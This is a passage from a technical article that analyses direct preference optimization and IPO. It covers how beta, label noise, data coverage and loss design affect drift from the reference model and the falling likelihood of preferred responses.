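| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.622 | 0.512 |

In the last row, DPO's optimum is the same whether beta is 1, 10 or a million. Azar and colleagues conclude that the penalty weakens as preferences approach certainty.

The penalty does fade as preferences approach certainty, but slowly when beta is large. With one dissenter in a million, a beta of 10 still holds the probability of the better response to 0.80. Raising that probability to 0.99 would take about one dissenter in 10^20. The training data do not record people's true preference probabilities. If they did, a large beta would nearly always work, because there are few questions on which nobody would disagree.

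### One label per pair

Most preference datasets hold one label for each pair. Suppose 80% of people would prefer the first response. A single label always makes the preference look unanimous, and one time in five it favors the less popular response. Three labels all agree 52% of the time, and ten labels all agree 11% of the time. Whenever all the labels agree, the estimated probability is 0 or 1, and the best fit to the data has an infinite margin.

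Disagreement on this scale is normal. *ROPO* (2024) reports from earlier studies that 20% to 40% of labels are wrong or ambiguous, whether people or language models assigned them. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates above 25% for HH-RLHF, a widely used dialogue dataset.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves this under two assumptions: no response appears in more than one pair, and the model has a separate parameter for every response. Every minimizer of the DPO loss then sends the margin of every training pair to infinity, for any beta. The paper interprets this to mean that beta can slow the optimizer's approach to this degenerate solution but cannot change the solution itself. It grants that the setting is simplistic, but argues that it resembles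 practice, where each pair has one or a few labels and the model has billions of parameters.

Theoretical guarantees for DPO generally have to exclude this case. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that an unrestricted predictor minimizes DPO's expected loss only if it equals the log-odds of the preference, which the paper defines as plus or minus infinity at certainty. Its later results assume that the log-odds are finite, and its bounds for finite datasets apply to models whose scores are clipped to a fixed range. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), which studies a more pessimistic version of DPO, defines the ordinary DPO solution "assuming that the empirical minimum is attained". A sufficiently flexible model attains no such minimum on a dataset of disjoint pairs with one label each.

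### How a reward model protects RLHF

Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF avoids this problem, despite using the same labels and the same Bradley-Terry loss, because its reward model fits the labels badly. The best fit would need an infinite difference in reward, but developers regularize reward models, and training stops at finite values. Suppose the reward model ends up with a difference of 3 between the two responses above. Reinforcement learning then weighs a finite reward against the penalty, so beta has an effect again, and the better response gets a probability of 0.95 at beta 1 and 0.57 at beta 10.

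DPO's reward is beta times the log-ratio between the language model and its reference, so fitting the labels perfectly means moving the model far from the reference. DPO has no separate reward model that could underfit the labels and limit this drift.

RLHF is therefore protected from this drift by a reward model that underfits the labels, not by reinforcement learning itself. A reward model with enough capacity, trained without regularization until it fitted every label, would give the reinforcement learning stage ever larger reward differences. Conversely, Azar and colleagues prove that whenever some finite reward minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, DPO and RLHF reach the same optimum, even if the preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Fisch and colleagues conclude that a separate reward model is worth keeping because it is easier to regularize than a language model.

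### Deriving IPO

Azar and colleagues replace the log-odds with a function that stays bounded, and the simplest is the identity, Ψ(q) = q. The model then maximizes its average probability of winning, minus the penalty. Write w(y) for the probability that y beats a response drawn from the data source. Putting w in the place of the reward gives the optimal margin of a over b:

(w(a) − w(b)) / beta.

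Since w lies between 0 and 1, this margin cannot exceed 1/beta, however certain the annotators are. In the two-response example with unanimous annotators, the better response is compared with itself half the time, which counts as a win probability of 0.5, and with the other response half the time, which it always beats. Its w is therefore 0.75, and the other response's is 0.25. The difference is 0.5, so the better response gets probability σ(0.5/beta), as in the bottom row of the table.

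To train a model this way, one could minimize the squared difference between its margin and the optimal one. But w is an average over many comparisons, and the dataset may hold only one comparison per response. Azar and colleagues prove that a single label can stand in for the difference in win rates. Let the label be 1 if a won and 0 if it lost, and minimize the average of

(margin − label/beta)².

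The label for any one pair is a crude estimate. But the margin is the log-ratio of a minus the log-ratio of b, so after the square is expanded, each term containing the label involves the log-ratio of only one response. Averaging over opponents turns the label in that term into the response's win rate. The proof requires both responses to be drawn independently from the same source, which is not the case when a dataset pairs a strong model's answers with a weak model's.

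Each labelled pair enters the average twice, once in each order. In one order the label is 1 and the loss is (margin − 1/beta)². In the other the label is 0 and the loss is margin². The mean of the two equals, up to a constant,

(margin − 1/(2 · beta))².

The IPO loss regresses every margin onto the same target, which is 0.5 at beta 1, 5 at beta 0.1, and 50 at beta 0.01. Once a margin passes the target, the loss pulls it back, which the DPO loss never does for a pair that no other data contradict. IPO's lower KL in the Pythia experiments fits this account.

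IPO does not recover how divided people are from a single label. If people would split 80 to 20, the right margin in the two-response example is 0.3/beta, but with one label IPO's target is 0.5/beta, or −0.5/beta if the label came from the minority. DPO makes the same mistake, but IPO limits its size. IPO also sets the same target for every pair labelled once, whether the chosen response was far better or barely better. The target limits only the margins of pairs in the data, so responses outside those pairs can still drift.

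### Which beta is it?

The same beta keeps the model closer to its reference in IPO than in DPO. When 80% of annotators agree, a beta of 1 raises the better response's probability to 0.80 under DPO and 0.574 under IPO. When annotators are almost evenly split, DPO's optimal margin in the two-response example is about four times IPO's.

Papers also scale the IPO target differently. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write the loss as (beta · margin − 1)², so the target is 1/beta, twice the original. Their beta of 0.1 corresponds to 0.05 in Azar and colleagues' version. Im and Li keep the original target. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) multiplies the KL term by 1/beta, so a larger beta weakens the penalty.

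Software adds a larger discrepancy through length normalization, which also separates SimPO's beta from DPO's. According to one version of the *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's training library, the IPO loss averages log-probabilities over the tokens of a response, while the DPO loss sums them. The documentation attributes the averaging to the IPO paper, but the formula in that paper uses the probability of the whole response. Switching from DPO to IPO in that library without changing beta could therefore greatly weaken the restraint, even for someone who believed the switch had strengthened it.

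### Label smoothing

A much smaller change to DPO, called conservative DPO, also gives the margin a finite target. It assumes that each label is wrong with some probability e, and trains on 1 − e times the DPO loss for the pair as labelled plus e times the loss for the pair with its labels swapped. This applies label smoothing, a standard technique against overfitting in classifiers. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) credits the method to Mitchell (2023).

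Setting the derivative to zero shows that a pair with one label now comes to rest where σ(beta · margin) = 1 − e, that is, at

margin = (1/beta) · log((1 − e)/e).

When beta is 0.1 and label smoothing assumes that 10% of labels are wrong (e = 0.1), the margin stops at 22 instead of growing without limit. With e at 0.2, it stops at 14. For a pair labelled once, IPO's target corresponds to a beta times margin of 0.5, which DPO with label smoothing reaches when it assumes that about 38% of labels are wrong.

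Chowdhury and colleagues object that smoothing biases the result. If annotators flip labels at random, the smoothed loss does not average out to the loss on clean labels. They propose a "robust" loss that does, which subtracts the swapped term instead of adding it and divides by 1 − 2e. It did better than both plain and smoothed DPO on film-review sentiment and on helpful-and-harmless dialogues with added label noise.

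The robust loss, however, makes drift worse. On a lone pair, as the margin grows, the push on it fades to zero under plain DPO and reverses under smoothing. Under the robust loss, the push never falls below a fixed level, which is 40% of its starting strength when e is 0.2. Chowdhury and colleagues prove their guarantee for a restricted class of models with good data coverage, where many pairs constrain the same parameters. In the setting of Fisch and colleagues, where each pair is labelled once, the robust loss would drive the margin to infinity faster than DPO does. A method can therefore cope better with wrong labels while drifting further from the reference.

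Smoothing also treats every pair as equally doubtful, whereas *DPO-PRO* amounts to DPO with an added penalty for overconfidence where the preference signal is weak.

### The experiments behind the critique

Azar and colleagues tested their argument on problems with three or four possible responses and no prompt. In the three-response problems, the model was three numbers that a softmax turned into probabilities. They trained it for 18,000 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, drawing nine pairs per step, and repeated each setting with ten random seeds.

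In the first experiment, the data contained one comparison of each pair, and the results formed a total ordering in which a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. DPO gave all the probability to a at every beta tested. IPO did so only when beta was small, and stayed near the reference model when beta was large.

The second experiment concerned a response, c, that never wins. DPO drove c's probability to zero at every beta, while under IPO the probability fell gradually as beta fell. Azar and colleagues expect this case to be the more common one in real data, since a small dataset will contain many responses that appear once and lose. The printed dataset cannot be the one they used, though, because it contains only two comparisons, a beating b and b beating a. With those data, neither loss has a gradient on c's parameter, so c must have lost at least one comparison that the paper leaves out.

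The last experiment used four responses with these probabilities that the row response beats the column response:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The first three responses form a cycle, in which 1 usually beats 2, 2 usually beats 3, and 3 usually beats 1. No set of rewards can reproduce a cycle, because differences in reward must sum to zero around any loop. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger model does not remove the resulting error. IPO again stayed closer to the uniform reference as beta rose, but DPO did not. At beta 0.1, IPO picked response 4 as the best, which beats every other response, while DPO picked response 1. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the 0.99 in response 1's row.

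That explanation does not follow from the table. If training compares all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate, which is 0.69 for response 4 and 0.50 for response 1. The average log-odds also favour response 4, by 0.82 to 0.60. DPO's optimum should therefore also be response 4, and the reported result may depend on which comparisons the experiment sampled.

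None of these experiments used a language model, and Azar and colleagues leave such tests to future work. The experiments also repeated their data far more than fine-tuning typically does. The dataset had only three pairs, so 18,000 steps with nine pairs per step used each pair about 54,000 times, while DPO runs on language models typically use each pair one to six times.

### How far a real run gets

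Under the logistic loss, the margin grows more and more slowly. If a single pair's margin grows at a rate proportional to the size of the loss gradient with respect to that margin, the time needed to reach a given margin is proportional to e^x + x − 1, where x is beta times the margin. At beta 0.1, reaching a margin of 50 takes 56 times as long as reaching 10, and reaching 100 takes 145 times as long as reaching 50. Once the margin is large, training ten times as long adds only about 2.3/beta to it.

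Fisch and colleagues are right about where training eventually leads, but a run of fixed length stops before it gets there, at a point that depends strongly on beta. Beta can therefore control drift in the measured sweeps even though, in the limit, it should make no difference on pairs labelled only once. Adam weakens the slowing effect of shrinking gradients because it scales up its steps as the gradients shrink.

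Early stopping then provides some of the restraint that people attribute to the penalty. Azar and colleagues mention it as a practical safeguard. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) note in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* that stopping gradient descent early acts like a limit on how far the weights can move from their starting values. However, a small change in the weights can still greatly change the probability of some responses.

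Real networks also share parameters across pairs, whereas the theorem assumes separate ones. Training on one pair therefore changes the margins of others, and pairs the network cannot distinguish act as repeated labels for one comparison. If a hundred such pairs split 80 to 20, the best-fitting margin is the log-odds of 80%, which is finite. This keeps the margin from growing without limit until the network learns to distinguish the pairs, which a large model can do if it trains for long enough.

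Agarwal and colleagues ran the comparison on a T5 language model with 770 million parameters that summarized Reddit posts. They tried betas of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for each loss. A Gemini model judged the summaries against those of the starting model. Quality rose at a similar rate under DPO and IPO at first. Under DPO, it peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while under IPO it held steady. At the end of training, the average margin was 73 under DPO and 4.7 under IPO. The probabilities of both responses in a pair had fallen under both losses, but much less under IPO.

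At DPO's beta of 0.1, a margin of 73 gives a product of 7.3, which corresponds to a preference of 99.93%. The human raters in the original DPO paper agreed about summaries far less often than that, so the run had gone far past any margin their opinions would justify, as the critique predicts. The loss is also almost flat at that point, so the data barely constrain whether the margin should be 70 or 80. Two things weaken the comparison with IPO. The plotted DPO runs used beta 0.1 and the IPO runs beta 0.5, because DPO did best at the lower value. And if the IPO margin comes from a run at beta 0.5, it is more than twice its target of 2, so IPO did not hold the margin at its target either.

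Tang and colleagues found less difference between the losses. They attribute the stronger restraint of IPO and SLiC in the toy problem to losses that stop falling at large margins. But when they tuned beta separately for each loss on a summarization task, the losses performed similarly. A more controlled experiment also showed a similar trade-off between quality and distance from the reference. The two studies are compatible if IPO mainly helps by tolerating overlong training. A developer who tunes beta and keeps the best checkpoint may gain little from IPO.

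Im and Li offer theoretical support for this view. They analyze training that stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, and their guarantee covers DPO, IPO and SLiC. Early in training, all three losses push the margin up from zero, and they differ only when it is large. If the preferred and rejected cases are well separated and the data plentiful, the model misorders almost no new pairs until the share of flipped labels approaches one half. Im and Li checked this pattern by training Llama-3.1-8B with some labels flipped. The result concerns the order of responses, though, and a model can order pairs correctly at any distance from its reference.

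An experiment with very unreliable labels suggests that a large beta does help in practice. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), a model judged its own answers to create the preference pairs, and the researchers suspect that many of the labels were close to arbitrary. DPO at the standard beta of 0.1 solved only 5.06% of problems at the first attempt. The best setting, at beta 5, solved 13.56%, which was still worse than supervised fine-tuning. The sweep may overstate the effect of beta, since the best setting also had its own learning rate and number of epochs, and the paper gives no KL measurements. But the direction of the effect makes sense for a run of finite length, because the push from a mislabelled pair falls to 1% of its starting strength by a margin of 1.1 at beta 5, but only by a margin of 53 at beta 0.1.

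## What does the loss leave unconstrained outside the training pairs?

The DPO loss constrains the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, but not their combined probability. If training halves both probabilities, each log-ratio falls by log 2, so the margin and the loss stay the same. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which do not appear in the loss. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. It exists at every beta, even when the labels are perfectly reliable and the preferences are far from certain.

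### Equal losses, unequal distances

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the data compare only A with B. In every row of the table below, A is four times as likely as B, so the margin is log 4, or about 1.39.

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64, 0.16, 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
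| 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 0.08, 0.02, 0.90 | 1.17 | 1.54 |
| 0.008, 0.002, 0.99 | 1.54 | 3.36 |

For a pair in which the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.22 in every row at beta 1 and 0.63 in every row at beta 0.1. Beta affects the margin that training targets, but no value of beta makes the loss favour one row over another. The penalized objective behind RLHF would distinguish the rows because it averages over the model's own responses, 90% of which are C in the third row. It would also need a reward for C, which a reward model supplies, though that reward may be inaccurate.

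Reverse KL cannot exceed log 5, or 1.61, in this example. If C had a reference probability of one in a million, the limit would be 13.8.

A guarantee about the DPO loss is therefore a guarantee about ratios. Wills and colleagues prove theirs for "contextual preference accuracy", which measures how often the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other response's is higher under the trained model than under the reference. They point out that both responses may lose probability while this accuracy improves. All four rows have the same accuracy.

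### The part of the loss that acts as a penalty

The DPO loss does contain a restraint of sorts. Tang and colleagues isolate it with a Taylor expansion around a margin of zero, where the model still equals the reference. For DPO, the expansion is

loss ≈ log 2 − (beta/2) · (average margin) + (beta²/8) · (average squared margin).

The preferences enter through the average-margin term, which falls as the chosen responses become more likely relative to the rejected ones. The squared term does not depend on the preference labels and is smallest when every margin is zero, so it pulls the model back toward the reference, at least on the responses in the data.

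The second-order Taylor expansion of the DPO loss around a zero margin is accurate while beta times the margin is small. When that product is 1, the expansion gives 0.318 and the true loss is 0.313. When it is 4, the expansion gives 0.69 and the true loss is 0.02.

Guo and colleagues derive a split that holds exactly. With x for beta times the margin, their result for a single pair amounts to

loss = log 2 − x/2 + log cosh(x/2),

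where cosh(z) is the average of e^z and e^−z. The last term equals the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability σ(x). For small x it is close to x²/8, as in the expansion. For large x it approaches x/2 − log 2, which cancels the rest of the formula, so the restraint on a lone pair never overcomes the push.

Neither version of the restraint is the reverse KL, because both are averages over pairs in the dataset. Tang and colleagues work out when the squared term would act like the reverse KL. Write L(y) for the log-ratio of a response and g(y) for the gradient of log p(y) with respect to the model's parameters. The derivation has three steps:

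1. Take half the squared margin, averaged over pairs y and y′, and differentiate it while holding the sampled pairs fixed. This gives the average of (L(y) − L(y′)) · (g(y) − g(y′)).
2. Suppose y and y′ are independent samples from the trained model itself. The average of g is then zero, because the model's probabilities must always sum to one. The cross terms vanish and leave twice the average of L(y) · g(y).
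3. The gradient of reverse KL is the average of L(y) · g(y). The two gradients therefore point in the same direction and differ by a factor of 2, which the published derivation drops.

If the pairs come from any other source, the average of g is generally not zero and the match fails.

Beta weights the penalty for drifting from the reference model, as it does in RLHF, when the pairs are sampled from the current model and the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and are close to 50/50. Under these conditions, a step that lowers the expanded loss moves the model in the same direction as a step that raises the RLHF objective with the same beta. With a fixed dataset, beta weights a penalty on the responses in the dataset instead of those the current model generates.

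In the three-response example, half the average squared margin over A–B pairs is 0.96 in every row, but over pairs that the model samples itself, it is 0.25 in the first row and 1.07 in the third.

Tang and colleagues also construct a case in which the two penalties can move in opposite directions. The responses are points on a line, the reference model is a mixture of three bell curves, and the trained model is the reference shifted sideways. The data come from three narrower curves at other positions. Both penalties are zero when the shift is zero, and they rise and fall together near that point. But the squared term has other minima well away from it, and gradient descent on the squared term can settle in one of them and leave the KL large.

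Tang and colleagues found much the same behavior in a language model with 700 million parameters trained to summarize. They trained it on the squared loss at a range of betas and recorded the squared term and the KL during each run. At large beta the squared term stayed small and the KL followed it, but at small beta the squared term grew quickly and the KL no longer followed it closely. Where the two were well correlated, the squared term ranged from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL from about 0.3 to 32. They describe the variation in the KL as much more drastic, which is true in absolute terms, though both ranges span a factor of about 100. In a related experiment with six different losses, the choice of loss hardly affected the KL at small beta, but at large beta the squared losses kept the model closer to the reference than the others did.

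Beta partly controls the model's true distance from the reference model at the start of training, but it loses that control as the model moves away. A large beta helps partly because it keeps the model close enough to the reference that the dataset penalty still resembles the KL divergence.

### Responses missing from the data

IPO gives the margin a finite target but still leaves the probabilities of responses outside the training pairs unconstrained. In an appendix, Azar and colleagues give an example in which the reference model is uniform over three responses and the data compare only the first two. The IPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the first two probabilities have the right ratio. If annotators always prefer the first response and beta is 0.5, that ratio is e. The three probabilities could then be 0.731, 0.269 and 0, or 0.0073, 0.0027 and 0.99. Infinitely many models minimize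 the loss, but only one of them solves the penalized objective.

Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's solution is unique under two conditions. The source of the data must be able to produce the same set of responses as the reference model, and the search must include only models that give positive probability to all of those responses and no others.

In their example the drift stays below log 3, because the reference gives the third response a probability of one third. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, remove this limit. (PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in RLHF.) Their reference model gives the first two responses a probability of one half each and the third a probability of zero. The dataset is a single pair, in which the first response beats the second. Writing a and b for the trained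 model's probabilities of these two, the DPO loss is

log(1 + (b/a)^beta),

which is zero whenever b is zero. Probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 therefore minimize it just as well as 1, 0 and 0. PPO with a KL penalty could never produce the first of these, since its optimal model multiplies each reference probability by some factor, and zero times any factor is zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that every model that reward modelling followed by PPO can reach also minimizes the DPO loss, but that the reverse is false. The theorem assumes that both stages of RLHF reach their exact optimum.

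Song and colleagues point out a weakness in the example. With one unanimous comparison, the best-fitting difference in reward is infinite, so one could blame the failure on the labels rather than the missing response. They set out to prove that the same failure can occur without extreme preferences or large errors in the learned reward.

### An accurate reward and infinite drift

Song and colleagues assume that people's true rewards are bounded, that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the reference model supplied the responses in the data. They also assume that DPO has learned well, meaning that on responses sampled from the reference, the average squared difference between the true reward and the reward implied by the DPO model is at most a small number ε. The implied reward is beta times the log-ratio, plus a constant for the prompt. This last assumption is generous to DPO,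 because preference data determine rewards only up to an unknown constant, so the loss alone could not ensure such accuracy.

Even so, if the reference does not cover every response, some model that meets this standard has infinite reverse KL. The proof again uses three responses, of which the reference model can produce only the first two:

1. Set the scale of the rewards so that the normalizing sum Z equals 1. The optimal model then gives each of the first two responses its reference probability times exp(reward/beta). These two probabilities sum to one, and the third response gets nothing.
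2. Consider a model whose implied reward is too low by √ε on both of the first two responses. Its average squared error is exactly ε, so it meets the assumption.
3. Its probabilities for those responses are the optimal ones multiplied by exp(−√ε/beta). Their sum is now less than one.
4. The remainder has to go to the third response. The reference gives that response a probability of zero, so its log-ratio is infinite, and so is the reverse KL.

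Suppose the optimal probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, beta is 0.1, and the reward error is 0.01. The model in the proof then has probabilities of 0.724, 0.181 and 0.095, so about one response in ten is one the reference would never write. With the same reward error, the third response would have a probability of 1% at beta 1 and 63% at beta 0.01. A larger beta reduces this probability but doesn't eliminate it. In each case, both rewards are off by the same amount, so the margin between them is exactly right and the DPO loss is at its minimum.

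For IPO, Song and colleagues make the stronger assumption that training finds an exact minimizer of the loss with unlimited data. Such a minimizer has the right ratio between the probabilities of the first two responses, but their total can be anything, as in Azar and colleagues' appendix. Here the reference model gives the third response zero probability, so the KL is infinite if the trained model gives it any. Song and colleagues conjecture that other losses on fixed pairs fail in the same way, but they prove that reverse KL stays below a finite limit in online training as long as the learned reward is bounded.

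### What full coverage guarantees

Song and colleagues also prove a positive result. Global coverage sets a limit, C, on the ratio of trained to reference probability. If DPO has also learned the reward with average squared error ε, its model falls short of the best achievable value of the penalized objective by at most a constant times

C · √ε.

The objective includes the KL penalty, so this rules out infinite drift as well.

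The proof first shows that the shortfall is at most an average error in reward differences, taken over pairs with one response from the optimal model and one from the DPO model. The learned reward is accurate on the reference model's responses, which may be quite different from the responses in these pairs. But coverage means that neither model makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference model does, so the average squared error on these pairs is at most C² times the average squared error on pairs from the reference model.

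The theorem shows which condition matters but offers little assurance about language models. With the earlier figure of at least 10^470 for C, ε would have to be below about 10^−940 for the bound to be informative. Agarwal and colleagues object that the original derivation of DPO relies on coverage assumptions that it never states formally. Their own bound, which applies to DPO, IPO, SLiC and several variants, also depends on coverage, and on the curvature of the loss.

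A weaker condition requires coverage only of models within some reverse KL of the reference. This helps a method that can enforce such a limit, but the ratios can still be enormous. If a model gives a response 1% of the time and the reference is e^100 times less likely to give it, that response adds only 1 to the reverse KL. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) adopts this local condition for a method that regularizes with the model's own unlabelled responses, and notes that a limit on KL does not guarantee bounded ratios.

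*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) changes the penalty to use a chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the reference model's, not only with the logarithm of that ratio. Its guarantee requires the data to cover only the model one hopes to match, not every model that training might return.

### From impossible responses to rare ones

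Language models compute token probabilities with a softmax, which never gives exactly zero. Every response therefore has a positive reference probability and the reverse KL cannot be infinite, so the constructions of Xu and colleagues and of Song and colleagues do not apply literally. The reverse KL instead has a finite limit, which grows as responses become rarer under the reference model and reaches 230 nats for a response with reference probability 10^−100.

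A second construction by Song and colleagues works without any zeros. Suppose the reference model writes a certain response once in 10,000 times, and DPO overestimates its reward by 10 while getting every other reward right. The average squared error is only 10²/10,000, or 0.01. But at beta 0.1, an error of 10 multiplies the response's weight by e^100, so the trained model writes almost nothing else. The forward KL is then about 91 and the reverse KL about 9. Making the response rarer and the error larger can push the forward KL as high as desired while the average error goes to zero.

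A typical dataset would be unlikely to expose such a mistake. If a particular response occurs once in 10,000 samples and each prompt has two sampled responses, the chance that either one is that response is about one in 5,000.

### Where training goes

These results show which solutions the loss permits, but not that an optimizer starting from the reference model would reach the bad ones. In the simplest case, it does not. In that case, each response has its own score, which a softmax converts into a probability. With the earlier reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for A, B and C, each gradient step raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged, so nothing pushes the model toward the rows in which C dominates. When the margin reaches log 4, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, and the reverse KL is 0.16, close to the minimum of 0.15 for that margin.

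Real networks differ because the same parameters affect every response. An update that raises the margin between A and B also changes the score of C, by an amount that depends on how the network represents the three. Xu and colleagues tested this on small neural networks with eight prompts and eight possible responses to each, using data that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response absent from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model in their RLHF run also overvalued some unseen responses, but the KL penalty in PPO kept their probabilities low.

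Shifting probability toward unseen responses is sometimes desirable. For example, suppose the rewards of three responses are linear in two features. The first response has only the first feature, the third has only the second, and the second has half of each. The rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, and the training data compares only the first two responses. If the model's scores are also linear in the features, that comparison determines the score of the third response. Starting from a uniform reference with beta 10, the optimal probabilities are 0.20, 0.31 and 0.49, so both responses in the data lose probability to the unseen third response, which is the best. Song and colleagues use a similar example, but the printed version swaps the two reward weights, which makes the first response the best.

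They also simulated a larger case, with 100 responses described by 16 features and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the best response, which was not among those 50, more likely, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. In such a model, the data needs to cover 16 directions rather than 100 separate responses, which is far easier.

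The result was different when responses shared no features. Song and colleagues simulated 500 independent responses, with data on half of them, and report that DPO raised the average probability of the other half, whatever their quality. This is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. If each response has its own softmax score and plain gradient descent starts from a uniform reference, the sum of the covered responses' scores stays constant. Spreading those scores out can only increase the covered responses' total probability, so the uncovered responses should become less likely. The reported rise probably depends on a different optimizer or parameterization, and it is weak evidence that DPO favours unseen responses in general.

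Because parameters are shared, training can also shift probability the wrong way among responses that do appear in the data. In a counterexample by Gopalan and colleagues, three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0. DPO trained on unbalanced data gives them probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32 respectively, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.895. IPO fails in a similar way. When the data has ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.48 and 0.31, and the average reward rises to 1.17. The reverse KL is about 0.05 in the first case and 0.06 in the second, so the mix of pairs changed the direction of the model's drift but had almost no effect on its size.

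A large language model lies somewhere between these cases. Its shared parameters rule out many of the solutions that the loss alone would permit, and starting from the reference rules out more. But no theorem establishes which responses gain probability when a network with billions of parameters trains on tens of thousands of pairs. Beta does not determine which ones do either, because it acts only through the margins of those pairs. The drift in measured runs is large but finite, as expected from the softmax argument.

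### Restoring the missing penalty

Guo and colleagues argue that the restraint in the DPO loss could in principle cover every possible response, not only the labelled pairs, because the restraining term in their exact split of the loss does not depend on which response won. They prove that if it did cover every response, and if the resulting loss had a minimum, all responses absent from the data would have the same ratio of trained to reference probability at that minimum. Responses that tend to win would have a higher ratio, and responses that tend to lose would have a lower one.

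The first row of the table at the start fits this pattern. The ratios for A, B and C are 1.6, 0.4 and 1, so the ratio for C, the unseen response, lies between those for the winner and the loser. In the third row, the ratios are 0.2, 0.05 and 4.5, which the full penalty would exclude.

The full penalty is impossible to compute for language because it requires a sum over all responses. Adding samples to the restraining term would help only with the responses sampled. It would also slow training, since Guo and colleagues note that generating text is typically 10 to 100 times slower than training on it.

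### What no offline method can avoid

Part of the problem would remain under any loss. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound for every method that learns only from a fixed set of preferences. In the worst case, once the dataset is large enough, the KL divergence between the optimal model and the learned one shrinks no faster than

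coverage / number of pairs,

up to a constant. Coverage here measures how well the model that wrote the data represents the optimal one. If a different language model wrote the responses, the bound uses that model's coverage instead. A better loss can bring a method closer to this limit but cannot beat it without new responses.

The limit becomes stricter as beta falls. The same paper cites a result by Foster and colleagues that in the worst case any learner, online or offline, needs a number of samples roughly equal to the coverage of its target, which grows exponentially with 1/beta. The formula for the optimal model explains this growth. If the rewards for a prompt span 1 unit, then at beta 0.1 the optimal model can raise the likelihood of one response relative to another by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. At beta 0.01, the factor is e^100. A dataset with two responses per prompt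 is therefore almost certain not to cover the targets defined by the small betas that do well on chat benchmarks.

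## Why does the probability of preferred responses fall?

DPO training is supposed to make chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. In many runs both become less likely, and the loss still improves because the probability of the rejected responses falls further. This does not explain why training lowers the probability of responses that annotators preferred.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. By their definition, it occurs when training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses in the dataset. When training starts from the reference model, as it usually does, the average log-ratio of the chosen responses therefore becomes negative.

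### How large is the fall?

Pal et al. and Tajwar et al. both described the fall in early 2024. According to Razin et al., both groups suspected that it was caused by pairs whose two responses are very similar, and Tajwar et al. also pointed to limited model capacity and to training on many pairs at once. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers for DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses toward zero, though this doesn't mean they were measured reaching zero.

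The probability of preferred responses falls in several model families. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to summarize Reddit posts, and DPO lowered the log-probability of both preferred and rejected responses on the evaluation set. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found the same with several Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, each trained on 5,000 pairs. The log-probability of the preferred responses usually rose slightly at first and then fell, always more slowly than that of the rejected ones.

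*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of the size of the fall by comparing DPO with a variant that gives the rejected response's log-ratio 5% less weight. Perplexity on chosen responses from a test set was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 after the variant. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 19 means that the tokens were on average as improbable as picks from 19 equally likely options. The difference is 1.45 in log-probability per token, or about 430 over a response of 300 tokens. This compares two trained models, so it does not measure the fall from the starting point, but *DPO-Shift* also reports that the average log-probability of chosen responses in the test set was lower after DPO than before it.

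Some reported declines only partly reverse an earlier rise. *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, plots beta times the log-ratio for each response. Under DPO, this quantity rose for the chosen response and then fell to about +2, while for the rejected response it reached −25. The positive value means that the chosen response was still more likely than under the reference model, so its decline is not displacement in the sense of Razin and colleagues.

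### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues removed as many conditions as they could to find out which ones the fall requires. Each of their prompts contains a statement, and the model writes a single token to say whether it agrees. They fine-tuned three models for one epoch on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table gives averages over ten runs with different prompts, at the point in training where the preferred token's probability had fallen the most.

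| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token before DPO | At its lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.27 |
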